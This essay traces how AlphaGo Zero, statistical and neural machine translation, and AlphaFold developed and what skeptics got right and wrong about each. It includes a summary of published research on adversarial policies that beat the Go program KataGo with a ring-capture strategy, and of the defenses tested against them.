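Brundage thought it was too soon to say whether AlphaGo needed its human games. DeepMind answered the question in October 2017 with AlphaGo Zero, which started from completely random play and learned without human games. DeepMind also removed the playouts and merged the two networks into one.

The program could improve without a teacher because search makes a network play better than it does alone. The network suggests moves, and the search looks ahead and often finds a better one. Training then adjusts the network to suggest the moves the search selected and to predict the game's winner, so the next search starts from better suggestions. AlphaZero applied the same procedure to chess and shogi (Japanese chess), starting with only the rules of each game. When it beat Stockfish at chess, AlphaZero searched 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million (Hsu, 2020,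 *AI and Play, Part 2*).

### Was it intuition?

People who said Go needed something like intuition were more or less right. In 1997 the New York Times reporter wrote that a decent Go program would have to recognize subtle, complex patterns, and the policy network does roughly that. It selects a few plausible moves in a position without examining any replies. Those who said the chess method would fail at Go were also right, since nobody has beaten a Go champion with alpha-beta search and a hand-written formula.

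They misjudged how hard the pattern recognition would be to achieve and what it would mean. The reporter had also written that a computer Go champion would be a sign of AI "truly beginning to become as good as the real thing", but in 2016 he wrote, "That doesn't seem so true anymore." The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told him that AlphaGo could not generalize even to similar games with different rules, and that it needed millions of examples where people seem to need a few. She was playing down the result after the event, but her criticism was specific. Part of it no longer applied to AlphaZero, which used one training procedure for three games, though DeepMind had to train a separate network for each.

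Few people seem to have expected random playouts to take programs as far as they did, or human games to become unnecessary. Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program had already learned by playing itself in 1992, as Hsu notes, but neural networks had done less well in games without dice. AlphaGo combined deep learning with search, and one researcher in the Future of Life Institute's *Are Humans Dethroned in Go?* (2016) called it the first clear hybrid of the two.

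### Losing to bad players

The programs that came out of this work are far stronger than any human, but a bad player can beat them. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained programs solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo learns by self-play, much as AlphaZero does. The attacker plays repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo. It has no access to KataGo's parameters, but it can run positions through the network to predict the replies.

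The researchers' first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, but almost on a technicality. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the computer scoring rules. The researchers blocked this tactic and trained another attacker, which exploited a real weakness. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones, then surrounds and captures the whole ring. KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and often detects the danger only one move before the capture.

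The second attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo's search made 4,096 passes through the tree per move, enough to play much better than the best humans. With ten million passes, which take more than an hour per move on good home hardware, the attacker still won 72% of 50 games, although amateurs easily beat the attacker itself. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

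Other superhuman programs share the weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. Those rates are low, but a player this weak should have won none. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the strategy from the game records and used it without computer help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time. He even won after giving the bot nine free stones, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose.

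KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its training games from positions with such rings. The old attacker soon stopped winning, but after more training it won 47% of its games against the defended version at 4,096 passes.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues then tested three defenses in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). The first was KataGo's own defense, after much more training. For the second, they alternated for nine rounds between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which builds up its view of the board from small neighborhoods, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant points directly. They trained new attackers against each finished system.

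| Defense | Search passes per move | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ring positions (May 2024) | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defenses did make attacks harder. An attacker trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute won 81% of its games against the nine-round system at 512 passes but only 4% at 4,096. *ResTNet* (2024) reports that a network mixing convolutional and transformer layers significantly reduced the original attack's average success rate, which had been 70.44%. Tseng and colleagues describe such a hybrid as more robust but still vulnerable.

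The nine-round experiment shows most clearly how KataGo's weakness differs from a human one. In each round KataGo quickly learned to beat the latest attacker, then lost to a ring with a slightly different shape or different stones inside it. To a person the variations look much the same, and someone who understands one can defend against the others. It is easy to explain to a novice what to watch for.

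Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play causes the weakness, since the vision transformer had it too. A program that only plays copies of itself may never face an opponent that attacks its rings, so it can keep misjudging them without losing. Training on human games might not have corrected the mistake, because large rings are rare in those too.

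## Which method made machine translation work?

AlphaGo Zero could learn Go from the rules alone because the rules determine who has won. No comparable rules determine whether a translation is good, and translators use knowledge that isn't in the source text. The best-known argument against machine translation, published in 1960, was that a program would need to know the relative sizes of boxes and pens to recognize that "pen" means a playpen in "The box was in the pen."

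It was partly a reply to the mathematician Warren Weaver, who in *Translation* (1949), a memorandum he sent to about two hundred acquaintances, imagined reading a book through a mask with a hole one word wide. A reader who sees only the word "fast" can't tell whether it means rapid or motionless. Widening the hole to show N words on either side makes the meaning clear if N is large enough. Weaver wanted researchers to find the smallest N that would give the right meaning in a tolerable share of cases.

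Warren Weaver thought translation was fundamentally statistical. He wrote that perfect translation was "almost surely unattainable", but that translation with a stated percentage of errors was almost surely attainable. He also suggested treating a foreign text as English in code, which a computer might decipher. But the approach he found most promising was to translate by way of a universal language, which he hoped to find underlying all the others.

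### The box in the pen

Yehoshua Bar-Hillel knew the field from the inside. In June 1952 he was probably the only person in the world working on machine translation more than half-time, by his own account in *The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960). His argument is in an appendix to that survey, *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*. A boy called John has been looking for his toy box and finally finds it: "The box was in the pen." The argument goes like this:

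1. "Pen" can mean a writing instrument or an enclosure for small children, and a translator normally has to choose between two different words.
2. Every competent reader knows that this pen is a playpen.
3. Readers know this because they know roughly how big toy boxes, playpens and writing pens are. Neither the grammar of the sentence nor a dictionary contains that information.
4. To have such knowledge whenever it was needed, a machine would require a "universal encyclopedia" as well as a dictionary.
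5. That idea is "utterly chimerical", because the number of facts people know is in a sense infinite. Anyone who knows that a room contains exactly eight chairs also knows that it contains more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them, and nobody had seriously proposed a way to make a machine infer the same things in the same circumstances.

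Bar-Hillel concluded that "no existing or imaginable program" would choose the right meaning, except by an arbitrary trick that would fail on the next example.

Bar-Hillel thought Weaver had made a simple mistake. A whole book settles the meaning of its middle word only for the intelligent readers it was written for, he argued, and a machine could process every word and still not know how big a playpen is.

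Bar-Hillel admitted that he did not know how common such sentences were, and that a whole scientific article might not contain one. But if they appeared at all, a machine could match a qualified translator only with the help of a human editor. He therefore wanted researchers to give up full automation and work on a partnership between machine and editor, which he thought could soon be commercially useful.

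Bar-Hillel claimed that machines could not produce high-quality translations on their own, though the scope of his claim varied. In the appendix he wrote that fully automatic high-quality translation would not arrive "in the foreseeable future", but in the main survey he called it unattainable "not only in the near future but altogether". In the survey he also warned against overestimating statistics. He argued that a machine should never choose a word only because it is the most frequent translation, since the result may read smoothly and still be wrong, with little to warn the reader.

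In a much less quoted passage of the survey, about a group at MIT, Bar-Hillel wrote that he did not believe machines would ever consistently translate well unless their programs enabled them to learn, "in a sophisticated sense of this word".

American funding for machine translation collapsed after a National Academy of Sciences committee, ALPAC, reported on the field in 1966. According to The Scientist's *Machine Translation Resurrected*, the National Science Foundation gave the field no further attention until 1985. As Yorick Wilks (1993) pointed out in *Developments in MT Research in the US*, the committee was concerned with economics, and found that machines could not yet compete with human translators for work of the same quality. It did not dismiss any particular method. Those who continued mostly wrote rules and dictionaries by hand. The most successful of their systems, Systran, found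 paying users for its rough translations.

### Speech recognition came first

The method that displaced hand-written rules came from speech recognition. In 1972 Frederick Jelinek, an information theorist, took over a new speech group at IBM in which only four people knew anything about speech. The US defense research agency ARPA was funding rival projects, most of which matched recordings against stored templates and relied on hand-written rules. In *The Dawn of Statistical ASR and MT* (Jelinek, 2009), he called Dragon "clearly the best" system. Two graduate students, Jim and Janet Baker, had built it with hidden Markov models. Jelinek was not a neutral judge, since IBM used the same technique and later hired both Bakers.

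IBM's speech recognizer looked for the word sequence W that maximized P(W) × P(A|W), where A is the recorded sound. P(A|W), the probability that someone saying those words would produce that sound, came from hidden Markov models. P(W) is the probability that someone would say those words at all. Stan Petrick, a linguist in the group, offered to supply P(W), saying "Don't worry, I will just make a little grammar," but he never did.

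The group used trigrams instead, sequences of three words. To estimate how likely "house" is after "the white", a program counts how often "the white house" occurs in a large body of text and divides by the number of times "the white" occurs. If a valid trigram is missing from the text, its estimated probability is zero and the recognizer can never choose it. The IBM researchers fixed this by mixing in the frequencies of word pairs and single words. By 1984 their system could transcribe sentences from a 5,000-word vocabulary in roughly real time, provided that the speaker paused between words and had first helped to train it.

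### Translation by counting

In 1987 the group began to apply the same formula to translation. For a source sentence S, the program looks for the translation T with the highest value of

P(T) × P(S|T)

This follows from Bayes' rule. The program searches for the most probable T given S, and P(T|S) equals P(T) × P(S|T) / P(S). Since S is the same for every candidate, P(S) does not affect which T is most probable.

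Estimating how likely the original is given the translation lets the two factors correct each other, even though it may seem backward. P(S|T) measures whether the candidate accounts for the words of the original. It can be quite crude about word order and style, because P(T) favors candidates that read like normal text in the target language.

The researchers estimated both factors from the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in English and French. The proceedings don't mark which word translates which, and the program had no dictionary, so it had to work that out. Suppose it has just two pairs of phrases, "la maison" with "the house" and "la fleur" with "the flower". At first it treats every French word in a pair as equally likely to correspond to each English word. "La" appears alongside "the" twice, but alongside "house" and "flower" only once each. After one round of counting,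 the probability that "la" corresponds to "the" is therefore 50%, compared with 25% each for "house" and "flower". The program then counts again, giving more weight to the more likely pairings, and the 50% becomes 60%. Since "la" now accounts for more of "the", the probability that "maison" corresponds to "house" rises from 50% to 57%. Both probabilities approach 100% with further rounds.

Bar-Hillel's sentence shows how the two factors work together. (IBM translated from French, but his sentence has to go the other way.) The French for a writing pen is "stylo", and a playpen is a "parc", which is also the word for a park. The rest of the sentence is the same for both, so the choice depends on two numbers for each word. The values here are invented:

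| French word | Probability after "dans le" ("in the") | Probability of "pen", given this word | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| stylo | 0.0001 | 0.8 | 0.00008 |
| parc | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.0002 |

The program correctly chooses "parc", but only because French writers often mention things that happen in parks. Given "The ink was in the pen", it would wrongly choose "parc" (playpen) again, because a trigram model uses only the two previous words and "ink" is further back. Bar-Hillel had said that this kind of arbitrary success would fail on the next example.

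### "The crude force of computers"

The group submitted its first results to the 1988 meeting of COLING, a major conference on computational linguistics. An anonymous reviewer wrote that Weaver had already proposed a statistical approach in 1949 and that it was "universally recognized as mistaken by 1950". The reviewer added, "The crude force of computers is not science." So the reviewer objected that the method didn't work and that it wouldn't count as science even if it did.

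The reviewer's history was wrong. In 1960 Bar-Hillel was still complaining that almost every author on machine translation had repeated Weaver's mistake about context.

Jelinek calls this a rejection, but COLING published the paper, *A Statistical Approach to Language Translation* (Brown, Cocke and colleagues, 1988). In *A critique of Statistical Machine Translation*, Andy Way credits the open-mindedness of the program chair, Eva Hajičová, and her adviser, Makoto Nagao. Nagao also had doubts about hand-written rules, and in 1984 he had proposed translating by analogy with stored examples. Specialists were therefore divided, even at the conference whose reviewer considered the question settled. Peter Brown, the paper's first author, later worked in finance and kept the review on his office wall.

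Brown also presented the work to a panel at another conference that year. Way asked people who were there what they remembered. Pierre Isabelle recalled listeners shaking their heads, "grunts of disbelief or even of hostility", and a chaotic discussion because nobody had understood the talk well enough to object to it. Harold Somers, who sat next to Brown, remembered an audience that was "incredulous, dismissive or hostile". Walter Daelemans said some researchers from Leuven laughed the method off as word-by-word translation again, which he thought was probably fair at the time.

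These are memories from about two decades later, and they conflict. Isabelle believed Brown had said that statistics was about to eradicate rule-based research, while Brown denied that he would have said anything so antagonistic. These memories are decent evidence of the mood in the room, but not of anyone's exact position.

Wilks argued in print in 1993 that statistics alone had proved insufficient for machine translation. Although he had long favored building knowledge of meaning into programs, he conceded that IBM had done better than many sceptics expected. But in recent tests on new texts, IBM's system had done significantly worse than Systran. He wrote that purely statistical translation had "topped out" at about 40% of sentences acceptably translated, and that IBM had then started adding word-form tables and other linguistic information. He compared this to stone soup, in which the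 stone gets the credit but the other ingredients supply the flavor.

Wilks's main technical reason was that trigrams cover only three words, while every language has connections between words that are further apart. He thought even four-word sequences would take too much computation. He gave an example much like Bar-Hillel's: "The soldiers fired at the women and I saw several fall." To translate "several" into a language with genders, a translator has to know who is likely to fall when soldiers fire at women. Wilks accepted that a large enough collection of text would contain statistical traces of any such regularity, but he doubted that anyone could gather or use that much. He wrote that generating whole novels would be trivial if programs could handle sequences of 75,000 words, but that it was "just not practical" to go beyond three.

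Wilks was right about trigrams. Language models now routinely work with more than 75,000 words at once, though they don't do it by counting word sequences.

By 1996 both sides were borrowing from each other. In *Statistical versus knowledge-based machine translation*, a debate edited by Craig Knoblock that year, Sergei Nirenburg said translation was too complex for "the current statistical processing methods". He also compared translation with chess, where programs with little knowledge of strategy were beating those that AI researchers had designed to reason about it. He admitted that if statistics succeeded, rule-based translation might be beaten too. He suggested that the fashion for statistics would pass, since such swings seemed to happen roughly every thirty years. Kenneth Church, who worked on statistical methods himself, thought neither approach had made much progress.

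The winners misjudged the next step too. Jelinek says that his group disliked its "crude" trigrams and was "sure" that grammar would do better. In 1987 it paid the University of Lancaster to mark the grammatical structure of a large collection of English sentences, so that a program could learn grammar from them. The group also hoped that knowing each word's part of speech would help to predict the next word, and was disappointed. Brown told Way that he had always seen an enormous role for linguistics, once the mathematics was right. (Jelinek's famous quip that his system improved every time he fired a linguist seems to have been about speech recognition.)

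Statistical systems had taken over translation research by about 2000, and in the next few years they moved from translating single words to short phrases. Adding grammar brought some gains later in that decade, but the big improvement came from a method that used no hand-supplied grammar.

### Neural networks

In 1993 Wilks joked that he was brought up to believe statistical translation was "firmly locked away in the attic", along with connectionism, an older name for neural network research. He added that critics could attack connectionist work for its small scale, but not IBM's statistical work.

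Scale had stopped being a problem by 2014, when Ilya Sutskever, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le at Google trained a network to translate whole sentences. One part of it read the source sentence and turned it into a fixed-length list of numbers. Another part produced the translation from that list, one word at a time. But a list of fixed length is a poor way to store a long sentence. Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio published a solution the same year, now called attention:

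1. The network turns each source word into its own list of numbers, which also reflects the words around it.
2. Before it produces each word of the translation, it gives every source word a weight. The weights add up to one.
3. It averages the lists according to these weights, so that the source words most relevant at that moment count most.
4. It uses the average, along with what it has translated so far, to assign a probability to every possible next word.

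Training adjusts all of this together, including how the network sets the weights. Programmers don't have to choose Weaver's N, because the network can use any word in the sentence and learns which ones matter. If the sentence contains "ink", the network can give "stylo" a higher probability. In 2016 Google began replacing its phrase-based translation service with a neural one, and reported that this cut translation errors by an average of about 60% on several major language pairs.

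The best translators today are general language models, which learn mainly by predicting text and can translate when asked. They come close to being the universal encyclopedia that Bar-Hillel thought absurd. He assumed that somebody would have to supply the facts, and nobody could write down every fact like "toy boxes fit in playpens." But language models pick up many such facts from enormous amounts of text, because knowing them helps predict it. They also learn to infer some facts from others, so they don't need a separate entry for each one.

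Bar-Hillel was right that good translation takes knowledge of the world and that, contrary to Weaver's view, the surrounding words are not enough by themselves. A language model works out the meaning of "pen" by combining the context with what it learned from other texts. His remark about learning machines has also held up well. But he wrongly concluded that because nobody could write the encyclopedia by hand, no imaginable program could have one.

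Recent documents would be a better test of this on a current model than his sentence. Textbooks have printed his sentence for decades, often with the answer, so the model has probably seen it in training.

### How good are the translations now?

The main annual comparison takes place at WMT, the Conference on Machine Translation. The organizers' 2024 report, *Findings of the WMT24 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2024), has the subtitle "The LLM Era is Here but MT is Not Solved Yet". LLM stands for large language model and MT for machine translation.

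A year later, the organizers made the test harder. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems that translated whole documents, many of which were only weeks or months old. For news, speech and social media, the organizers used a program to select the documents likely to be hardest to translate. Professional annotators then marked the errors in the translations.

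Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model, did best overall and beat the other systems in 14 language pairs. The organizers also entered human translations, which reached the top group in only six of 15 pairs, so at least one machine did better in the other nine. This far exceeds what Bar-Hillel thought possible without an editor, although the machines were compared with only one commissioned translation of each text, which may not be the best a person could do.

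Speech was the hardest material, probably because the automatic transcripts contained errors. Literary text was the easiest, although people usually expect literature to be the last thing machines will translate well. This result is weak evidence about novels, because the English sample was two chapters of an amateur story from a fan-fiction site, and the organizers had too little literary text to select the difficult parts, as they had done for news and speech. The best systems still had trouble with non-standard writing, specialist terms and grammatical gender in some languages.

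Automatic scores for machine translation can be misleading. The system Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in all but one language pair in the automatic scoring, but human annotators placed it well below the leaders. The organizers had warned in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues, 2025) that such scores may favor systems that produce several translations and pick one with a similar scoring program. For 2026 they planned to have people evaluate every system, as Tom Kocmi (2026) announced in *WMT26 General MT shared task*.

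Bar-Hillel's practical advice may have held up better than his proof. In *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task*, Kim, Park and Kim ranked the entries with an automatic judge. Translations post-edited by a person came first or second in every language pair where they appeared, with an average rank of 1.3. Translations written from scratch by people averaged 13.3, below many of the machines. These rankings also come from a program, and the researchers say that only human judgments can show how much of the gap is real.

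Human judges have also preferred edited translations. In *LocQE* (Haemmerl, Bretschner and Wuebker, 2026), annotators rated English-to-German translations from a company's own work. They preferred the version corrected by a human editor 61% of the time and the raw machine translation 14% of the time. The study covered one language pair and one company's material, but it showed that human editing still helped in a language with plenty of training text.

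Machine translation is harder for languages with little written text. Wilks argued in 1993 that many of the languages for which people most needed machine translation lacked large collections of translated text, and many smaller languages still lack them. When WMT added Maasai and Bhojpuri in 2025, it was unclear whether the usual automatic scores were meaningful for them. Some researchers working on such languages have gone back to older methods. The program on Machine Translate's *WMT26* page includes a language-model system that uses explicit linguistic knowledge and an entry for English and Northern Sámi built from dictionaries and translation rules.

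## Was protein structure predicted by the expected method?

In 2020 DeepMind, the company that built AlphaGo, won a contest to predict the shapes of proteins by such a wide margin that the organizers declared the main problem solved. Its program was a neural network trained on data. That probably didn't surprise specialists, who had been trying neural networks since the late 1980s. Many were using deep learning before DeepMind joined the contest.

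A protein is a chain of amino acids, called residues, which come in 20 common kinds. The chain folds into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. In 1961 Christian Anfinsen and his colleagues found that an enzyme they had unfolded in a test tube could refold correctly on its own. The amino acid sequence must therefore contain enough information to determine the shape, at least for proteins like that one. Measuring a shape in the laboratory can take months or years, whereas sequencing is cheap, so biologists have long wanted to compute the shape from the sequence.

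"Protein folding" often refers to two different questions: what shape a protein chain ends up in, and how it gets there. In the late 1960s Cyrus Levinthal pointed out that a chain can't find its shape by trying possibilities at random. A chain of 100 residues would need about 10⁵² years, yet most simple proteins fold in milliseconds to seconds. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, note that a program can predict the final shape without explaining how the chain finds it so fast. They compare such a program to a powerful new laboratory technique.

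### The methods before AlphaFold

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress, but some of them may have "predicted" shapes they already knew. John Moult and other scientists therefore set up a blind test in 1994 called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction), held every two years. The organizers collect proteins with unpublished shapes and give out only the sequences. Assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes without knowing who made each prediction. The first rounds went badly. After the second, one assessor joked that "failure can no longer be guaranteed", according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021).

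The most principled approach was to simulate the physics. A program calculates the forces between all the atoms, moves each atom a tiny distance, and repeats. At 2.5 femtoseconds per step, simulating one millisecond of folding takes 400 billion steps. Even on a purpose-built computer, such simulations had folded only small proteins of 10 to 80 residues from scratch.

As a shortcut, Rosetta, a program from David Baker's laboratory, looks up the shapes that short stretches of chain adopt in known proteins. It joins these fragments in many combinations and keeps the results with the lowest estimated energy.

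At the first CASP, the only reliable way to predict a protein's shape was to start from the known shape of a related protein. This works because proteins with similar sequences usually have similar shapes, but it doesn't help when no related protein has a known shape.

The last approach was to infer which residues touch each other from the way proteins have evolved. If two residues touch, a mutation in one may favor a compensating mutation in the other, so the two positions will tend to vary together across thousands of related proteins. Researchers tried this in the 1990s with little success, because positions can also vary together indirectly. If residue A touches B and B touches C, A and C will vary together even if they are far apart.

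Around 2010, researchers found good ways to separate direct from indirect correlations. The simplest is to invert the table of correlations and reverse the signs. For example, if the correlation is 0.5 between A and B, 0.5 between B and C, and 0.25 between A and C, this method gives couplings of 0.67 for the two pairs that touch and exactly 0 for A and C. Real tables are noisier and need separate entries for the 20 amino acids at every position, but the principle is the same.

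In July 2018, a few months before DeepMind's first CASP results, Delarue and Koehl reviewed the field in *Combined approaches from physics, statistics, and computer science*. They reported that specialists had long expected pure simulation to work only for small peptides (short chains), although faster computing had proved this too pessimistic on a few occasions. Learning from data, by contrast, was thriving, and at least 21 of the 23 methods that groups used to predict contacts at CASP in 2016 relied on machine learning. But Delarue and Koehl thought a trained model might miss atypical proteins, and that going from a list of contacts to a whole structure was "by no means an easy problem". They expected the future to combine physics with data, and they advised readers to watch the 2018 round.

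### AlphaFold 1

DeepMind's first program combined neural networks with the evolutionary approach. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who competed against it, described how it worked in a blog post, *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018):

1. The program finds related sequences and lines them up, so that matching positions form columns.
2. A neural network uses the correlations between columns to predict how far apart each pair of residues is. It gives a probability for each range of distances instead of a single answer.
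3. The program turns these probabilities into a score for any possible shape, in which lower is better.
4. It adds a conventional physics term, then adjusts the shape little by little in whatever direction lowers the total.

For one pair of residues at distance d, the score in the third step is

−ln(P(d) / P₀(d))

where P is the network's probability for that distance and P₀ is a reference probability that ignores the particular sequence. Distances are in angstroms (Å), or ten-billionths of a meter. If the network gives 40% to a distance of about 8 Å and the reference gives 10%, the score is −1.4, which pulls the two residues toward that distance. If the network gives only 5% where the reference gives 10%, the score is +0.7. The score works like an energy, but it applies to only one protein and its close relatives, whereas a physical energy formula is meant to work for any protein.

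Much of this came from academic research. Jinbo Xu's group showed in 2016 that deep networks could greatly improve contact prediction. A few weeks before the 2018 results, Xu posted a paper on predicting distances instead, and AlQuraishi recalled that some competitors expected Xu to win. Xu's program kept only the most likely distance for each pair, while AlphaFold used the whole range of probabilities. DeepMind first tried more complicated ways of building the shape, including assembling it from fragments, and found halfway through the contest that simply lowering the score worked just as well.

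CASP's main measure, GDT_TS, runs from 0 to 100. The assessors lay the predicted shape over the measured one and calculate the percentages of residues within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their correct positions. The score is the average of the four percentages, so a prediction with 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% would score 70. Random predictions get about 20, a roughly correct overall shape gets about 50, and anything above 95 is as accurate as a laboratory measurement.

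AlphaFold's median score in 2018 was 68.5 over all targets and 58.9 on the hardest, which had no known relative to copy. The assessors also ranked groups on the hardest targets by adding up how many standard deviations each prediction was above the average. According to *Structural Biology in the AlphaFold Era* (Balasco, Esposito and Vitagliano, 2025), the runner-up scored 36.6 and AlphaFold about 50% more. But AlphaFold had the best prediction for only about a third of the targets. AlQuraishi estimated that it had made roughly two rounds' worth of progress in one. He thought academic groups might have come close to the same result by combining Xu's distances with the runner-up's better folding software.

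### AlphaFold 2

For the 2020 contest DeepMind started again with a completely different design. Jumper, Evans and colleagues (2021), in *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*, describe the steps:

1. The program lines up related sequences in a table, as before, but the network works on the sequences themselves instead of a summary of their correlations. It can also use the shapes of known relatives.
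2. A second table has a cell for every pair of residues, in which the network builds up information about their relative positions.
3. Both tables pass through 48 blocks of layers. In each block the network uses attention, the mechanism that researchers first developed for translation, to decide which entries should influence which others. Each table also updates the other.
4. The cells for pairs update one another in triangles. If A is 5 Å from B and B is 5 Å from C, then A can't be more than 10 Å from C, so the network uses the first two pairs to revise the third.
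5. The last part of the network treats each residue as a loose piece with a position and a direction. All the pieces start at the same point, and the network moves and turns them into place. It is free to break the chain along the way, which lets it adjust every part at once.
6. The program runs its output through the whole network again a few times to refine it.

AlphaFold 1's network predicted distances, and a separate procedure turned these into a shape. In AlphaFold 2, training compares the predicted positions of atoms with their measured positions and adjusts the entire network to reduce the error. The measured shapes came from the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that experimenters had been filling since 1971. DeepMind also used a trained network to predict shapes for about 350,000 other sequences, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network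 on these and the measured shapes.

After AlphaFold 2 predicts a structure, a conventional physics program removes impossible bonds between atoms. Jumper and colleagues found that this step did not make the predictions more accurate. But AlphaFold 2's designers used what they knew about geometry and evolution to decide how information should flow through the network, so it was far from general-purpose.

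AlphaFold 2's median GDT_TS in 2020 was 92.4 over all targets and 87 on the hardest, and it made the best prediction for 88 of 97 targets. Its median error for the backbone of the chain was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 Å), compared with 2.8 Å for the runner-up. Counting all atoms, its error was 1.5 Å, compared with 3.5 Å. These errors are root-mean-square distances between predicted and measured atoms, leaving out the worst-fitting 5% of residues so that a few outliers don't dominate the result.

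The results were good enough to make the assessors suspicious. During the contest one of them, Nick Grishin, said the unidentified group was either close to solving the problem or had cheated. Lupas and colleagues checked by entering a protein of their own as a target. They had spent almost a decade failing to work out its structure from their X-ray data, so nobody could have looked up the answer. AlphaFold 2's prediction was accurate enough to let them solve the structure. The next best groups got the overall shape about right, but their predictions had too many local errors to be useful.

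### Did this solve protein folding?

Moult said at the end of the contest that the structure of single protein chains was now a solved problem. Some scientists objected that DeepMind had sidestepped the folding problem by finding associations between sequences and known shapes, according to Chemistry World's *Exploring AlphaFold's knowledge of energy landscapes*. The biophysicist George Rose similarly wrote in *Protein folding* (2021) that the successful prediction programs all relied on recognizing patterns, and that none came from a theory of the forces involved.

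Lupas and colleagues thought such objections "boil down to semantics". If the problem is to get from a sequence to a shape, a program that does so has solved it, even if nobody understands how. They added that much about folding remained open, including the path the chain takes and how it responds to its surroundings.

Researchers can test whether the programs have learned anything about that path. Outeiral, Nissley and Deane did so in *Current structure predictors are not learning the physics of protein folding* (2022), using 170 proteins whose folding had been studied in the laboratory, some of which fold in a single step and others through an intermediate stage. They modified seven prediction programs to output the partly built structures produced along the way, and usually ran each program 200 times per protein. They then checked whether the main parts of the protein came together all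 at once or in stages.

The programs did better than chance, but worse than counting the residues. Given one protein of each kind, chain length identifies which is which 74% of the time, compared with 67% for the best program, RoseTTAFold. Chain length was also better at predicting how fast proteins fold. For 11 proteins, the researchers had experimental evidence of which parts form first, and only one of the programs tested on these did better than chance. DeepMind also supplied runs of AlphaFold 2, which looked about as good as RoseTTAFold's, but the comparison is weak because there was only one run per protein.

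This is good evidence that the programs' intermediate structures are a poor guide to real folding, which is unsurprising because nobody trained the programs to reproduce the order in which a protein folds. A network could still have learned something about the forces that make one final shape more stable than another.

Roney and Ovchinnikov (2022), in *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold*, found evidence that AlphaFold 2 had learned something like an energy function, a way of scoring how well a sequence fits a shape. They suspected that the network needs related sequences mainly to find roughly the right shape to start from. To test both ideas, they gave it a protein's sequence and a candidate shape, but no related sequences. They ranked the candidates by the network's confidence and by how closely its output matched the candidate shape.

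In one test, AlphaFold 2 ranked thousands of candidate shapes for each of 133 proteins. Its rankings had an average correlation of 0.925 with the true quality of the candidates, compared with 0.760 for Rosetta's energy formula. AlphaFold 2 could therefore identify good shapes that it usually could not predict without a candidate shape or related sequences. It also ranked candidates better than every competing method on the proteins from the 2020 contest.

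Roney and Ovchinnikov said that by "energy" they did not mean the literal physical quantity. *Successful prediction of LC8 binding to intrinsically disordered proteins* (2025) similarly argues that what AlphaFold has learned probably resembles the natural energy function only near its lowest points. This would explain both sets of results, because a scoring function that is accurate only around the final shape can help predict that shape but is of little use for describing how an unfolded chain reaches it.

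### Mutations and moving parts

Even when predicting final shapes, AlphaFold can make errors that a good physical theory should not. Balasco and colleagues chose mutations that experiments had shown to highly destabilize a small, well-studied protein. Any one of them could stop the protein from folding, but AlphaFold still predicted the normal folded shape when the protein had eight of them at once.

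In *Adversarial Sequence Mutations in AlphaFold and ESMFold Reveal Nonphysical Structural Invariance*, Feldman, Brogi and Skolnick (2026) tested this on a larger scale with AlphaFold 3, the 2024 version. They took 200 proteins and replaced between 5% and 70% of the residues, choosing substitutions that should do the most damage. With 40% replaced, the predictions for single-chain proteins still had the same overall fold on average. The same was largely true of 15 proteins known to switch from one fold to another, even though the mutations targeted the parts that cause the switch.

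Feldman and colleagues suspect that AlphaFold relies heavily on shapes it has memorized. Their results fit this only partly, because its predictions for proteins with no close relative in the training data were just as insensitive to mutation as the others. They also compared most predictions with AlphaFold's prediction for the original protein, not with measurements of the mutated one, so it isn't clear how many of the 200 were wrong. The fold-switching proteins are stronger evidence, since experiments had shown that those changes matter. The predictions of ESMFold, a program based on a language model of protein sequences, changed much more with the same kinds of substitution, though nobody yet knows whether the new shapes are right.

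This part of the dispute has practical consequences. AlphaFold learned from proteins that had folded well enough for researchers to measure, and it tends to predict a folded structure for any sequence. A biologist who uses it to check whether a mutation disrupts a protein can therefore get a wrong answer that AlphaFold rates as high-confidence.

Some proteins have no single shape to predict. In *When artificial intelligence meets protein research*, Longhi, Ventura and colleagues (2025) discuss disordered proteins, which stay flexible for all or part of their length. AlphaFold often usefully marks these regions as low-confidence, but it tends to predict too many helices in them. Amyloids, clumps of protein that occur in several brain diseases, are even harder to predict. The same chain can form several stable amyloid structures, and evolution has usually not shaped the contacts within them,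 so there are no correlated mutations to learn from.

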